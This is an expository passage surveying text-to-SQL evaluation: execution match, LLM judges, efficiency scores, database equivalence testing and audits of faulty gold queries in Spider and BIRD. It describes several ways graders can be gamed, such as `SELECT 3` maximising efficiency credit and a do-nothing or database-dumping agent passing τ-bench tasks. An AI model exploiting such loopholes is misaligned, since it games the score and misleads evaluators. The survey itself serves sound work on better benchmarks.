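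With GPT-4o as the model, FLEX agreed with the experts on 93.5% of the queries, a kappa of 0.87. Two earlier methods that used language models as judges had agreed with the experts less than plain execution match did, one slightly (a kappa of 0.61) and the other considerably (0.52). Without the gold query, FLEX's kappa fell to 0.29, so the model was much better at comparing two queries than at judging one alone. A newer measure, ROSE, has the model first judge the query against the question and uses the gold query only to challenge that verdict. On its own set of expert judgements, ROSE beat the next-best measure's kappa by nearly 24%.

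Kim and colleagues used FLEX to rescore 50 systems. Scores rose by 2.6 points on average on both Spider and BIRD, and some systems moved by as many as eight places on Spider and five on BIRD. But on BIRD's hardest questions, false positives outnumbered false negatives and scores fell. Models fine-tuned on text-to-SQL data gained little, because they already tended to arrange their output as the gold queries do.

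There is some reason to doubt the overall rise in scores. SuperSQL, one of the two systems in the experts' sample, has an execution accuracy of 57.4% on BIRD. The experts' error rates imply a true figure of about 53%, but FLEX raised it to 64.1%. Of FLEX's 13 disagreements with the experts, 12 were over queries whose results had matched. In most of these cases, FLEX probably accepted queries whose results matched only by coincidence, which would make its scores too generous. FLEX's results are stronger evidence that execution match rejects many good queries than that systems deserve higher scores.

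### Speed as part of the score

Two correct queries can differ greatly in how long they take, so BIRD also had an efficiency measure, the Valid Efficiency Score. The survey *Next-Generation Database Interfaces* (2024) gives the formula. With E(s) as the running time of query s, a query whose result matches earns

√(E(sᵢ) / E(ŝᵢ)),

and one whose result does not match earns 0. The score is the average over all items. A query that takes a quarter of the gold query's time earns 2, and one that takes four times as long earns 0.5. Because timings vary, evaluators ran each correct query and its gold query 100 times, according to *CodeS*.

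The BIRD team (2024) stopped using the score for new submissions on 4 August 2024 because the time ratio has no upper limit, so a few extremely fast queries could hide that most of a system's queries were slow. For example, a query that runs 10,000 times as fast as an inefficient gold query scores 100, as much as 100 correct queries of ordinary speed combined.

The replacement score, described in *BAPPA* (2025), awards credit in steps. A query earns 1.25 if it is at least twice as fast as the gold query, 1 if it is faster by a smaller margin, and 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if it is slower. The cap limits how much any one item can distort the overall score. However, the score still depends on execution match, so a wrong query that happens to return the right result can earn extra credit for skipping necessary work. For example, if the correct answer to "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?"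 is 3, `SELECT 3` would probably earn the maximum because it reads no tables.

### When the task changes the data

Some database tasks have no result to compare. Suppose the stewards disqualify Bo from the Monaco race and ask for the points to be set to zero:

```sql
UPDATE results SET points = 0
WHERE driver_id = 2 AND race = 'Monaco'
```

The query changes the table but returns no rows. The comparator has to inspect the database afterwards.

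LiveSQLBench, a benchmark from BIRD's makers, includes such data-management tasks and grades them with test cases. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) does the same, using scripts that annotators write by hand for each task to check conditions on the final database. For Bo's disqualification, a script would check that his Monaco score is 0. Because a test case catches only the side effects its author thought of, the script should also check that nobody else's score has changed. Otherwise, the system could omit the `WHERE` clause, set every score to 0 and still pass.

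*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, instead compares the whole database with a target state. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records while following the company's policy. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises the marking as rigorous and deterministic, since an agent succeeds only if the database ends in the expected state. For some tasks, the program also checks the agent's replies for required text.

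A comparison of whole databases can catch any unwanted change, but it has the same weakness as a comparison of empty results. If the right response is to refuse, the target state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing reaches it. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks this way, but only 6% of the retail tasks. Requiring the response to include certain text adds little protection if that text is as simple as "4", since an agent can include it by printing everything in the database. An agent that did so passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

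Those figures make other scores hard to interpret. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on 50 of the airline tasks, and they scored from 10% to 54%. At least seven of them, including GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, scored below the 38% that an agent could get for doing nothing. Those models had presumably changed something they should not have, or failed at tasks that needed a change. Repeating the tasks to test for consistency worsens this problem, because an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time.

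Checking that the final state is correct also shows little about how the agent reached it. An agent might cancel the right booking without the authorisation the policy requires, or tell the customer something false about the refund rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore checks the agent's actions and its statements about the policy separately, and counts required actions the agent never took.

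## Testing whether two queries always agree

Two queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database that the schema allows. Execution match compares their results on only one. A database on which the results differ, called a counterexample, proves that the queries are not equivalent, but they could agree on a million databases and still differ on another.

### Why no program can settle every pair

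A program could generate every possible database, starting with the smallest, and run both queries on each. It will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, so not having found one yet doesn't show that none exists.

No cleverer program can avoid this problem for all of SQL. Take two queries on a table `numbers` with three whole-number columns:

```sql
SELECT 'yes' FROM numbers WHERE x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z = 42
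SELECT 'yes' FROM numbers WHERE 1 = 0
```

The query with `1 = 0` never returns anything, so the two are equivalent only if no three whole numbers have cubes that add up to 42. Mathematicians looked for such numbers for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three in 2019, each 17 digits long. A query can test any polynomial equation in this way. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. A program that decided equivalence for every pair of SQL queries could also tell this, so it cannot exist. Limiting the size of the numbers does not make such a program possible, because similar proofs use tables of unlimited length instead.

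Some programs can prove that two queries are equivalent, but only for restricted parts of SQL. Zhong and colleagues did not use the ones available in 2020 because those programs could not handle sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) leaves two such programs out of its comparison because they do not support foreign keys. Evaluators therefore use substitutes that provide less certainty than a proof.

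### Databases that expose near misses

Zhong and colleagues build a test suite around the mistakes a system is likely to make:

1. Make neighbour queries, each of which changes one thing in the gold query, such as a number, a comparison operator or a column, or leaves out a part.
2. Generate random databases that respect the column types and foreign keys. Mix in the constants from the gold query and values close to them.
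3. Run the gold query and its neighbours on each database. Keep the database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far can separate.

Take the gold query for "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?", which is `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id) FROM results WHERE points > 10`. The generator fills `drivers` first, so that it can pick each `driver_id` from ids that exist. Suppose it then produces three versions of `results`, with random strings for the races:

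- A: (1, p, 11) and (2, q, 10)
- B: (3, p, 4) and (3, q, 10)
- C: (2, p, 800) and (2, q, 11)

| Query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `points >= 10` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `points > 11` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no `WHERE` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no `DISTINCT` | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `COUNT(DISTINCT race)` | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Database A separates three neighbours from the gold query. B separates only two of the same three, so the program discards it. C separates the remaining two. The finished suite, A and C, accepts the correct candidate (a) and rejects (b), which lacks `DISTINCT`, and (c), which uses `>=`. It would also accept `SELECT 1`, because the gold query returns 1 on both databases. The procedure only looks for databases that separate neighbours from the gold query, and `SELECT 1` is not a neighbour. Real suites are much larger, which makes such a coincidence less likely.

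For Spider's 1,034 development questions, Zhong and colleagues made an average of 94 neighbours per gold query and tried 1,000 random databases per schema. This took about a week on 16 processors. Spider's original databases did not distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their gold queries, while the random ones distinguished more than 99%. Most of the rest were equivalent to the gold query. For example, `HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` and `HAVING COUNT(*) != 1` always agree because every group has at least one row.

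The suites averaged 42 databases per question. In 2020, execution match on Spider's original databases overstated the accuracy of the 21 submitted systems by an average of 6.5 percentage points compared with the suites, and by 9.0 points in the worst case. On the hardest questions, the average was 11.0 points and the worst case 17.6. But the inflation was similar for most systems, so the ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ between the two measures was 98% overall and 82% on the hardest questions.

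Random data still miss some cases. A query for dogs younger than the average age returns a different result from one that uses `<=` only if some dog is exactly the average age, and none of the 1,000 databases had such a dog. Gold queries with many conditions usually return nothing on random data, so *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) first looks for a database on which the gold query returns something, then checks whether that database separates the gold query from its neighbours.

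The suite also exercises every part of the gold query but may not exercise every part of the system's query, so it could miss a mistake that only matters in rare cases. Zhong and colleagues saw no system make such a mistake, but advised others to check again once researchers began optimising for the measure.

### Covering each step of the query

Neighbours resemble the gold query, but a language model may write a query with a different structure. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the players with the highest rating. The gold query selects every player for whom no higher rating exists. The system's query sorts the ratings and takes the top one, so it is wrong if two players tie for first place. A database that distinguishes the gold query from its neighbours need not contain such a tie. For instance, changing `<` to `<=` in the gold query makes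 it reject every player who has a rating, because each rating equals itself, and almost any database would expose that change.

ParSEval works from the query's logical plan, the series of operations, such as filtering, joining and grouping, that produce the result. For each operation, it lists the possible cases: a condition is true or false, a row appears once or repeatedly, a group is small or large, a row has a match in a join or does not. It then uses a constraint solver to build databases in which these cases occur. If the problem becomes too large for the solver, ParSEval guesses some of the values.

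A benchmark has to choose its databases before anyone submits a query, so Chen and colleagues also built suites from BIRD's gold queries alone. They then checked one system's output by hand. On BIRD's own databases, 180 non-equivalent queries had passed, about 12% of all the items, while 41 passed on the new suites. The new suites were also smaller, at 88 MB against 1.7 GB. Most of the 41 involved wrong joins or special data types and functions. For instance, when a system's query joins a table that the gold query never uses, the suite may have no rows in that table.

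Tests of generated code have the same weakness, since a wrong function can pass a handful of tests. Zhong and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their method might extend to Python. EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar remedy to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It alters existing test inputs to make new ones and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. The enlarged benchmark has about 80 times as many tests, and models score lower on it. As with SQL, if the reference solution is wrong, the extra tests can be wrong too.

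### Searching every small database

*VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches all databases up to a chosen size instead of sampling them at random. It turns the two queries and the schema's constraints into a logical formula that is true only of a database on which the queries return different results. A solver then either finds such a database or shows that none exists up to that size.

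Suppose `results` has at most two rows, each with a driver and a score. Let dᵢ be the driver in row i and pᵢ the points, and let qᵢ be true if the row exists and pᵢ > 10. If [·] stands for 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and ∧ means "and", the two queries return

- candidate (b): [q₁] + [q₂]
- gold query: [q₁] + [q₂] − [q₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ d₁ = d₂].

The results differ exactly when q₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ d₁ = d₂ is true. The solver might find d₁ = d₂ = 1 and p₁ = p₂ = 11, which describes one driver with two high scores. For candidate (a), it would show that no counterexample exists within the bound. If the bound allowed at most one row in `results`, it would find no counterexample for (b) either. That result would be correct for databases that small, but of little use to anyone marking the query.

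Yang He and colleagues tested VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries, most of them from the programming site LeetCode. It settled 77%, either by finding a counterexample or by proving equivalence up to the bound. The best earlier bounded verifier settled under 2%.

*SpotIt* applies this search to text-to-SQL scores. It extends VeriEQL to handle more operations on dates and text. SpotIt took the queries that ten systems wrote for BIRD's development questions, kept those that execution match had accepted, and searched for counterexamples with up to five rows per table. It then ran both queries on each counterexample in SQLite, and their results differed for 93–96% of the counterexamples. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little.

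The systems' accuracies fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and this time the ranking changed:

| System | Execution match | SpotIt |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3% (1st) | 58.8% (3rd) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.8% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.9% (6th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4th) | 59.5% (2nd) |

Trying each counterexample on the other systems' queries as well lowered scores by up to one more point.

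Depending on the system, SpotIt could not encode 3% to 6% of the accepted queries. Common obstacles were window functions such as `RANK`, which numbers rows by their position in an ordering, and recursive queries, which repeatedly extend their own output. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, it could encode only 61% of the accepted queries from one model and 51% from another. Queries that SpotIt cannot check still count as correct, so its scoring becomes more lenient as the SQL becomes more complex.

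### Tests against proofs

Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on one system's queries for BIRD. They labelled 979 of 1,534 queries by hand as not equivalent to the gold query and counted how many each tool exposed:

| Tool | Method | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | full proof | 27.9% |
| VeriEQL | bounded search | 46.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues' test suites | random databases | 76.3% |
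| ParSEval | databases that cover the query's plan | 91.0% |

ParSEval's developers supplied both the labels and the winning tool, but An and Rigger's later comparison also favours running the queries. The share of pairs that formal reasoning tools could not process was at least 20% on most of its six benchmarks, and 95% on queries written for Microsoft's SQL Server.

An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, fills small databases from a short list of values: two arbitrary ones, `NULL`, and the constants in the queries with their neighbours. It found more differences than any other tool in the comparison and took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair. It missed the difference between sorting by `LONGITUDE` and by its absolute value, `ABS(LONGITUDE)`, because the list contained no negative numbers. Of 1,111 pairs from Spider and BIRD that at least one tool had shown to differ, SQLWitness detected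 923 in all ten of its runs and 50 in none. VeriEQL detected 54% of those 50, so a solver is still worth running after the quicker tests.

Formal tools can also model SQL incorrectly. VeriEQL treated `name = 'a'` as equivalent to `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` without warning, an error that any database with a suitable row would expose. Its proof holds for its own model of SQL, which differs slightly from the SQL that an engine runs.

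### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample has to be a database that the schema allows, so the verdict can depend on a single constraint. For candidate (b), `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM results WHERE points > 10`, the smallest counterexample changes with the rule for `driver_id` in `results`:

| Rule for `driver_id` | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|
| may be missing | one row with 11 points and no driver |
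| must be present | two rows with 11 points for the same driver |
| must be present and unique | none, so (b) is correct |

*SpotIt* found a similar case in BIRD's medical data. For a question about male patients tested between 1995 and 1997, one query counted patients and the other counted examinations. Both returned 2 on BIRD's database. But `id` is not a key of the `examination` table, so the same patient can appear there twice, and the counts can differ on other data.

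Schemas often leave out rules that the real data always follow. Zhong and colleagues describe a table of basketball games with a column that says whether team A won. A random database could record that A won with the lower score, and a reasonable query would then be marked wrong because of a game that could not have happened.

One remedy is to infer the missing rules from the data. *Searching for Better Database Queries* treats a column as unique if its values are unique in the original database and its name contains a word such as "ID" or "Phone". In the Monaco data, `driver_id` in `results` meets both conditions. A suite built on this rule might never include a driver with two high scores, and would then accept (b). SpotIt+, a 2026 successor to *SpotIt*, also infers rules from example databases but has a language model check them. In a demonstration of *ParSEval*, Chen, Miao and colleagues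 (2026) let the user decide which keys to assume and whether duplicate rows matter.

Whether two queries are equivalent can depend on the database engine. The four drivers' Monaco scores add up to 66. In SQLite, `AVG(points)` gives 16.5, but `SUM(points)/COUNT(points)` gives 16, because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. An and Rigger report that MySQL returns the decimal for both expressions and SQL Server returns the whole number for both. A benchmark that runs on several systems therefore needs to search for counterexamples on each one.

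A benchmark also has to decide how to treat ties. Two queries that differ only in join order can return different rows if the engine breaks a tie differently. An and Rigger count such queries as not equivalent, which makes sense for someone debugging a program, but a benchmark that did the same would penalise a system for the engine's arbitrary choice.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two queries without running them, and it can apply a looser standard than strict equivalence. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) calls this relaxed or practical equivalence, and says people exploring business data often accept or even prefer it. For strict equivalence, LLM-SQL-Solver uses the Miniature & Mull prompt to have the model invent a small database, work through both queries on it and look for a difference. For the relaxed kind, it uses the Explain & Compare prompt to have the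 model explain each query and then judge whether they have the same purpose, ignoring minor differences.

Alrashed and colleagues tested both prompts on queries that call a language model and can return different results from run to run. They also tested their own framework, which splits each query in two. One part keeps the ordinary SQL and replaces the model call with `TRUE`, and the other keeps the model call. A judge then sees the question, the schema, the queries and all the results, rates the ordinary SQL and the model call separately, and gives an overall mark.

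| Method | BigQuery: right accepted | BigQuery: wrong rejected | ThalamusDB: right accepted | ThalamusDB: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 36% | 91% | 25% | 33% |
| Miniature & Mull | 68% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Explain & Compare | 76% | 91% | 92% | 67% |
| Split framework | 100% | 91% | 92% | 100% |

Miniature & Mull caught the missing `DISTINCT` that execution match had let through, because the model's invented data included duplicate rows. But it also rejected about a third of the correct queries. Adding the real results to the prompt made it less accurate, probably because they conflicted with the instruction to invent data. With the real results, Explain & Compare accepted a query that removed duplicates where the gold query kept them, because both had returned the same rows.

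The split framework was the most accurate, agreeing with the researchers' verdicts on 97% of the BigQuery queries and 93% of the ThalamusDB ones. But there were only 36 queries on BigQuery and 15 on ThalamusDB, of which three were wrong, and the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both wrote and judged the queries. These results are enough to reject execution match for such queries, but they don't show how well the framework would do on harder ones.

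Arif and Singh warn that a model judging the same pair of queries more than once may give different verdicts, so their method has the model rate its confidence and weights the score accordingly. A stored test suite gives the same verdict each time on ordinary SQL, which is a strong reason to prefer it for a public leaderboard.

A judge can also work without a gold query. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) checks the system's query against the question in two ways. In round-trip critique, a model translates the SQL back into English and judges whether the meaning has changed. Candidate (b) might be translated as "How many results were worth more than 10 points?", which no longer counts drivers. In synthetic execution, a model invents a small database, uses it to work out the answer to the question,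 and compares that answer with what the query returns. If Ana is the only driver with results worth more than 10 points and she has two of them, the answer should be 1, but (b) returns 2.

These methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a state-of-the-art generator but missed more than a third, which is too many for official benchmark scoring. They are more useful in a working system, which can decline to answer when they flag an error instead of returning a plausible but wrong result.

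### Agreement with a wrong gold query

Test suites and solvers compare a system's query with the gold query, not with the question. If the gold query is wrong, a better comparison can reject a correct query that a weaker one would have accepted.

This happened with a BIRD question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a protein. The gold query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes patients marked `-` but wrongly keeps those marked `+-`. On BIRD's data, the gold query and a correct one both return 1989-08-28. *SpotIt* found a database on which they differ, and all ten systems lost credit for the question.

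The developers examined 50 such disagreements for CSC-SQL, the top system under execution match. The system's query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in more than half. CSC-SQL lost 13.5 points in total after the developers also tested its queries on the other systems' counterexamples. If the sample is representative, only about 3.5 of those points reflect the system's own mistakes.

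## When the gold query is wrong

Wrong gold queries are overrepresented among the items on which good systems disagree with them, so the 50 disagreements that *SpotIt* examined do not show how common such queries are in BIRD as a whole. Finding the overall rate requires rereading items whether or not any system failed them. Several teams have done this, and their figures for BIRD's development questions range from 7% to 53%.

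### Early audits of WikiSQL, Spider and BIRD

An early warning about WikiSQL was that a system matched its gold answers more often than people did. For *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (2019), 246 crowd workers answered 1,551 test questions by reading the tables. They matched the gold answer on 88.3%, while the researchers' own system reached 91.0%. Ambiguous wording confused the workers but not the system, presumably because its training examples had taught it which reading usually matches WikiSQL's generated queries. *ColloQL* (2020) had annotators simplify WikiSQL questions and found that some of the original errors remained. One original question reads "How many winning drivers were the for the rnd equalling 5?"

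Early estimates of the error rate in Spider's gold queries were very low. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports five wrong gold queries, which cover seven of the 1,034 development items, or 0.7%. One question asks for airlines with "at least 10 flights", but the gold query has `> 10`.

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) judged the gold query and two leading systems' queries for the 102 development items that both systems had failed, without knowing which query was which. They accepted 81.6% of the queries from DIN-SQL, which uses GPT-4, 67.3% of the gold queries, and 25.5% of the queries from the other system, a fine-tuned model. The gold queries look worse here than they are overall, because the sample contains only items where both systems' queries had been marked wrong against them. The rejected gold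 queries, about 33, would be 3% of the full development set. Pourreza and Rafiei had also developed DIN-SQL, though the blind labelling limits any bias.

Some of the faults arose because SQLite accepts ambiguous queries. For example, `SELECT team, name FROM drivers GROUP BY team` returns one arbitrary driver per team in SQLite, but PostgreSQL rejects it. When Pourreza and Rafiei moved the benchmarks to PostgreSQL, it rejected 51 of Spider's development queries and 20 of BIRD's for this reason.

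Later auditors found many more errors in Spider. For *GBV-SQL* (2025), three graduate students found 183 gold errors among the development items the paper's system had failed and 62 among those it had passed, which together make up 24% of the development set. In one database, stray spaces in the text values make many gold queries fail.

Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, reviewed all 106 of BIRD's development questions about a bank. They found faults in 52 items (49%), but a wrong gold query in only 22 (21%). Many of the other faults were spelling or grammar mistakes, which need not make an answer wrong. One faulty gold query joins clients to accounts by district, so it pairs each client with every account in the same district. In samples of 20 questions from each of four other databases, the number of wrong gold queries ranged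 from one, for superheroes, to eight, for California schools.

After researchers corrected the bank queries, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt overtook DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, two methods that used the same model but split the task into several prompts. The new ranking is tentative because they ran each system only once, on 106 items.

The company Arcwise reviewed the 498 distinct items in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. Arcwise's SQL experts reported errors in 161 of them, or 32.3%.

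### A reviewing agent and four kinds of error

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, went through the same 498 items again with the help of an AI agent. They also audited Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on Snowflake. Only 121 of its 547 tasks have public gold queries, so they checked those. The audit had three stages:

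1. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, reads the question, the external knowledge, the gold query and the schema. It writes a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, runs it on the database and uses the result to choose the next test. After about five tests per BIRD item, it writes a report.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every fault the agent reported. All four discussed any disagreement.
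3. The researchers searched other items on the same database for the same faults, and added Arcwise's findings.

On Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 items, and the researchers confirmed 228. The agent missed 23 of Arcwise's 161, and the wider search added another 12, bringing the total to 263 items, or 52.8%. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers confirmed 70 of the 79 flagged items and found six more, for a total of 76, or 62.8%. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of the work, reported 80 items, or 66.1%. The difference may be because the earlier version used the questions as they stood before July 2025, when Spider 2.0's makers clarified some of them.

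They sorted the errors into four patterns. An item can show more than one.

| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev items | Spider 2.0-Snow items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | swapped longitude and latitude |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | lap times sorted as text |
| The item relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | K-12 enrolment |
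| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "doctor's diagnosis" |

The first example asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake takes the longitude first, so the query searches north-western Ukraine. The question and the query disagree, though the mistake may be in the question, since Spider 2.0 started from published queries.

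In the second example, the question is which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query ends in `ORDER BY T1.time DESC LIMIT 1`, but the column stores times as text. Text sorting compares characters from left to right, so "2:05" counts as larger than "11:00", and an eleven-minute lap would rank as faster than a two-minute one.

The third concerns California schools with the most pupils "from grades 1 through 12". The external knowledge equates this with K-12, and the gold query sorts by the K-12 enrolment column, which also counts kindergarten. The fourth asks for a "doctor's diagnosis", but two tables have a `Diagnosis` column and nothing indicates which to use.

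These faults do not all affect scores. BIRD's data contain no lap long enough to expose the error of sorting times as text, so Jin and colleagues had to add one of eleven minutes. On the original data, a system that sorted the times properly would have lost no marks. In the K-12 example, every system sees the misleading note and can earn the mark by following it. But in seven Spider 2.0-Snow tasks, the gold query deletes quotation marks from the output, which the question doesn't mention, and the comparator rejects any answer that keeps them. The rates of 52.8% and 62.8% cover all items with a fault, including those that don't produce wrong marks.

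### How many items are faulty

Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an error even if the gold query fits one reasonable reading. Excluding all 78 ambiguous items would still leave 185 faulty items in Mini-Dev, or 37%. The same calculation for Spider 2.0-Snow leaves 58 of 121, or 48%. Both figures are minimums, because some of the excluded items have other faults too.

The procedure could also have biased the rate up or down. The researchers read the agent's argument before they judged an item, which may have made them more likely to see a fault. But they did not examine every item the agent had passed, so they may have missed some faults.

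In an independent check by Zhou and colleagues, two PhD students reviewed a random sample of 200 items from BIRD's full development set, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 faulty items, or 34%. To estimate error rates for whole benchmarks, the team used its automatic detector, SALUS. Four language models each write a query for every question, and SALUS flags likely errors using 44 signals, such as whether the models' results match one another but not the gold answer.

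SALUS makes mistakes, so the team used hand-labelled samples to correct its count. Let d be the share of items it flags, t the share of faulty items it flags and f the share of sound items it flags by mistake. The true share of faulty items, e, then satisfies

d = t·e + f·(1 − e), so e = (d − f) / (t − f).

For the version of BIRD's development set that its makers revised in November 2025, d was 0.372, t was 0.86 and f was 0.09, which gives an estimate of about 37% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). For Spider's development set, the estimate is 27% (interval: 21% to 33%).

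Other audits of BIRD's development set produced quite different figures. For *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026), the researchers accepted 1,193 items because three language models agreed on them. Experts reviewed only the other 341 and corrected 259, so an item would have escaped expert review if the models made the same mistake as its annotator. For *MCI-SQL* (2026), annotators corrected 412 items in three rounds of review over 15 days. Zhou and colleagues also summarise two audits from 2025. One, for the benchmark NL2SQL-BUGs, found 106 faulty items, and the other, by the developers of the error detector SQLDriller, found 768.

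| Audit of BIRD development items | Items covered | Faulty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | 1,534 | 6.9% | language models with a list of error types, then people |
| *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* | 1,534 | 16.9% | experts, only where three models did not settle the item |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 | 26.9% | annotators, in three rounds |
| Arcwise | 498 | 32.3% | SQL experts |
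| Zhou and colleagues | 200, at random | 34.0% | two students, then professors |
| SQLDriller's developers | 1,534 | 50.1% | manual review |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 | 52.8% | agent, then the researchers |

The lower figures come mostly from audits in which people reviewed what language models had selected. The best-supported estimate for BIRD is a little over a third. It is based on a random sample that people read in full, and it is consistent with both Arcwise's count and the stricter version of the 52.8%. For Spider, the two recent audits of the development set point to about a quarter. Spider 2.0-Snow has had only one such audit, and the 121 tasks with public gold queries may not be typical of the other 426.

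### Why two annotators missed so much

In BIRD's double-blind annotation, two people wrote a query for each question. When given the notes, such writers matched the final gold queries about 93% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of the items. Auditors found faults in roughly seventy times that share, so most of the faults must be ones that both writers shared or that neither could have noticed. The 93% also measures agreement with the gold queries, so a person who makes the same mistake as the gold query is counted as correct.

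Many of these faults come from documentation that query writers and reviewers share. In the California schools data, the column `rtype` separates schools from districts, but BIRD's description file labels it "unuseful". A writer who trusted the file would leave the column out, as several gold queries about schools do. BIRD's medical notes give a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. This is a year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year, but any reviewer who follows the note will approve the result.

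People also make the same mistakes. Jin and colleagues repeatedly found `COUNT` without a necessary `DISTINCT`, the mistake in candidate (b) for the drivers question. Spotting other errors requires knowledge that few SQL experts have. Under Formula 1's rules, a driver who covers at least 90% of the winner's distance has finished the race, so drivers with the status "+1 Lap" usually count as finishers, but several gold queries leave them out. BIRD covers 37 professional fields, more than any small team of reviewers will know.

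Even if one writer had sorted lap times as text and the other as numbers, both queries would have returned the same driver and passed the check.

Further rounds of review help less than one might expect. When Zhu and Choi had experts correct BIRD's training items, 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed the next check, and some items took four rounds. The two students in Zhou and colleagues' audit initially agreed on only 86% of the items they labelled. Spider 2.0's second round of review found errors in only 5% of its tasks, but the later audit suggests that the reviewers missed many of the remaining errors.

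### How a wrong gold answer rewards the same mistake

Suppose a share e of the items have a wrong gold answer. A system answers a share p of the sound items correctly and reproduces the wrong answer on a share m of the faulty ones. Its score is then

score = (1 − e)·p + e·m.

Scoring against wrong gold queries rewards systems for repeating the annotators' mistakes. If 30% of the gold queries are wrong, a system that is right on 90% of the questions with correct gold queries, and repeats the annotators' mistake on 10% of the others, scores 66%. A weaker system, with rates of 80% and 50%, scores 71% and ranks above it.

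Jin and colleagues' results for two systems, CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL, show this effect. On four of the 100 BIRD items they corrected and rescored, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. CHESS included it and was marked wrong on all four. OpenSearch-SQL also left it out and, Jin and colleagues report, was marked correct on all four. Correcting these four gold queries therefore moved CHESS eight percentage points closer to OpenSearch-SQL.

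Fine-tuned models may be especially prone to repeating errors in gold queries, because they learn from training items with similar faults. Pourreza and Rafiei sorted the errors in their 102 Spider items by type. For three types, including the careless use of `GROUP BY`, the fine-tuned model's errors had the same distribution as those in the gold queries.

BIRD's own baseline scores also suggest that systems get credit on faulty items. If 37% of the revised development set is faulty, a system that answered every sound item correctly and never matched a faulty gold answer would score 63%. BIRD (2025) reports 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even if only 30% of the set is faulty, the low end of the estimate, Gemini would have needed to answer almost every sound item correctly to reach that score without credit from faulty ones. Some of that credit is harmless, since a faulty query can return the right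 answer and a system can guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question, but the rest comes from repeating mistakes in the gold queries.

### Sixteen systems on 100 corrected items

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 items at random from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 in which they found faults. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions, 17 external-knowledge notes and one schema description. For six items, they also added or changed data so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result. They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on both the original and corrected items.

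Twelve systems improved and four got worse, and the average system moved five places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, tied with GenaSQL, which had been sixth. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th, though its score dropped only from 71% to 69%. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose slightly.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 items. It was 0.85 between the rankings on the original 100 items and the full development set, so the sample had represented the leaderboard fairly well before the corrections.

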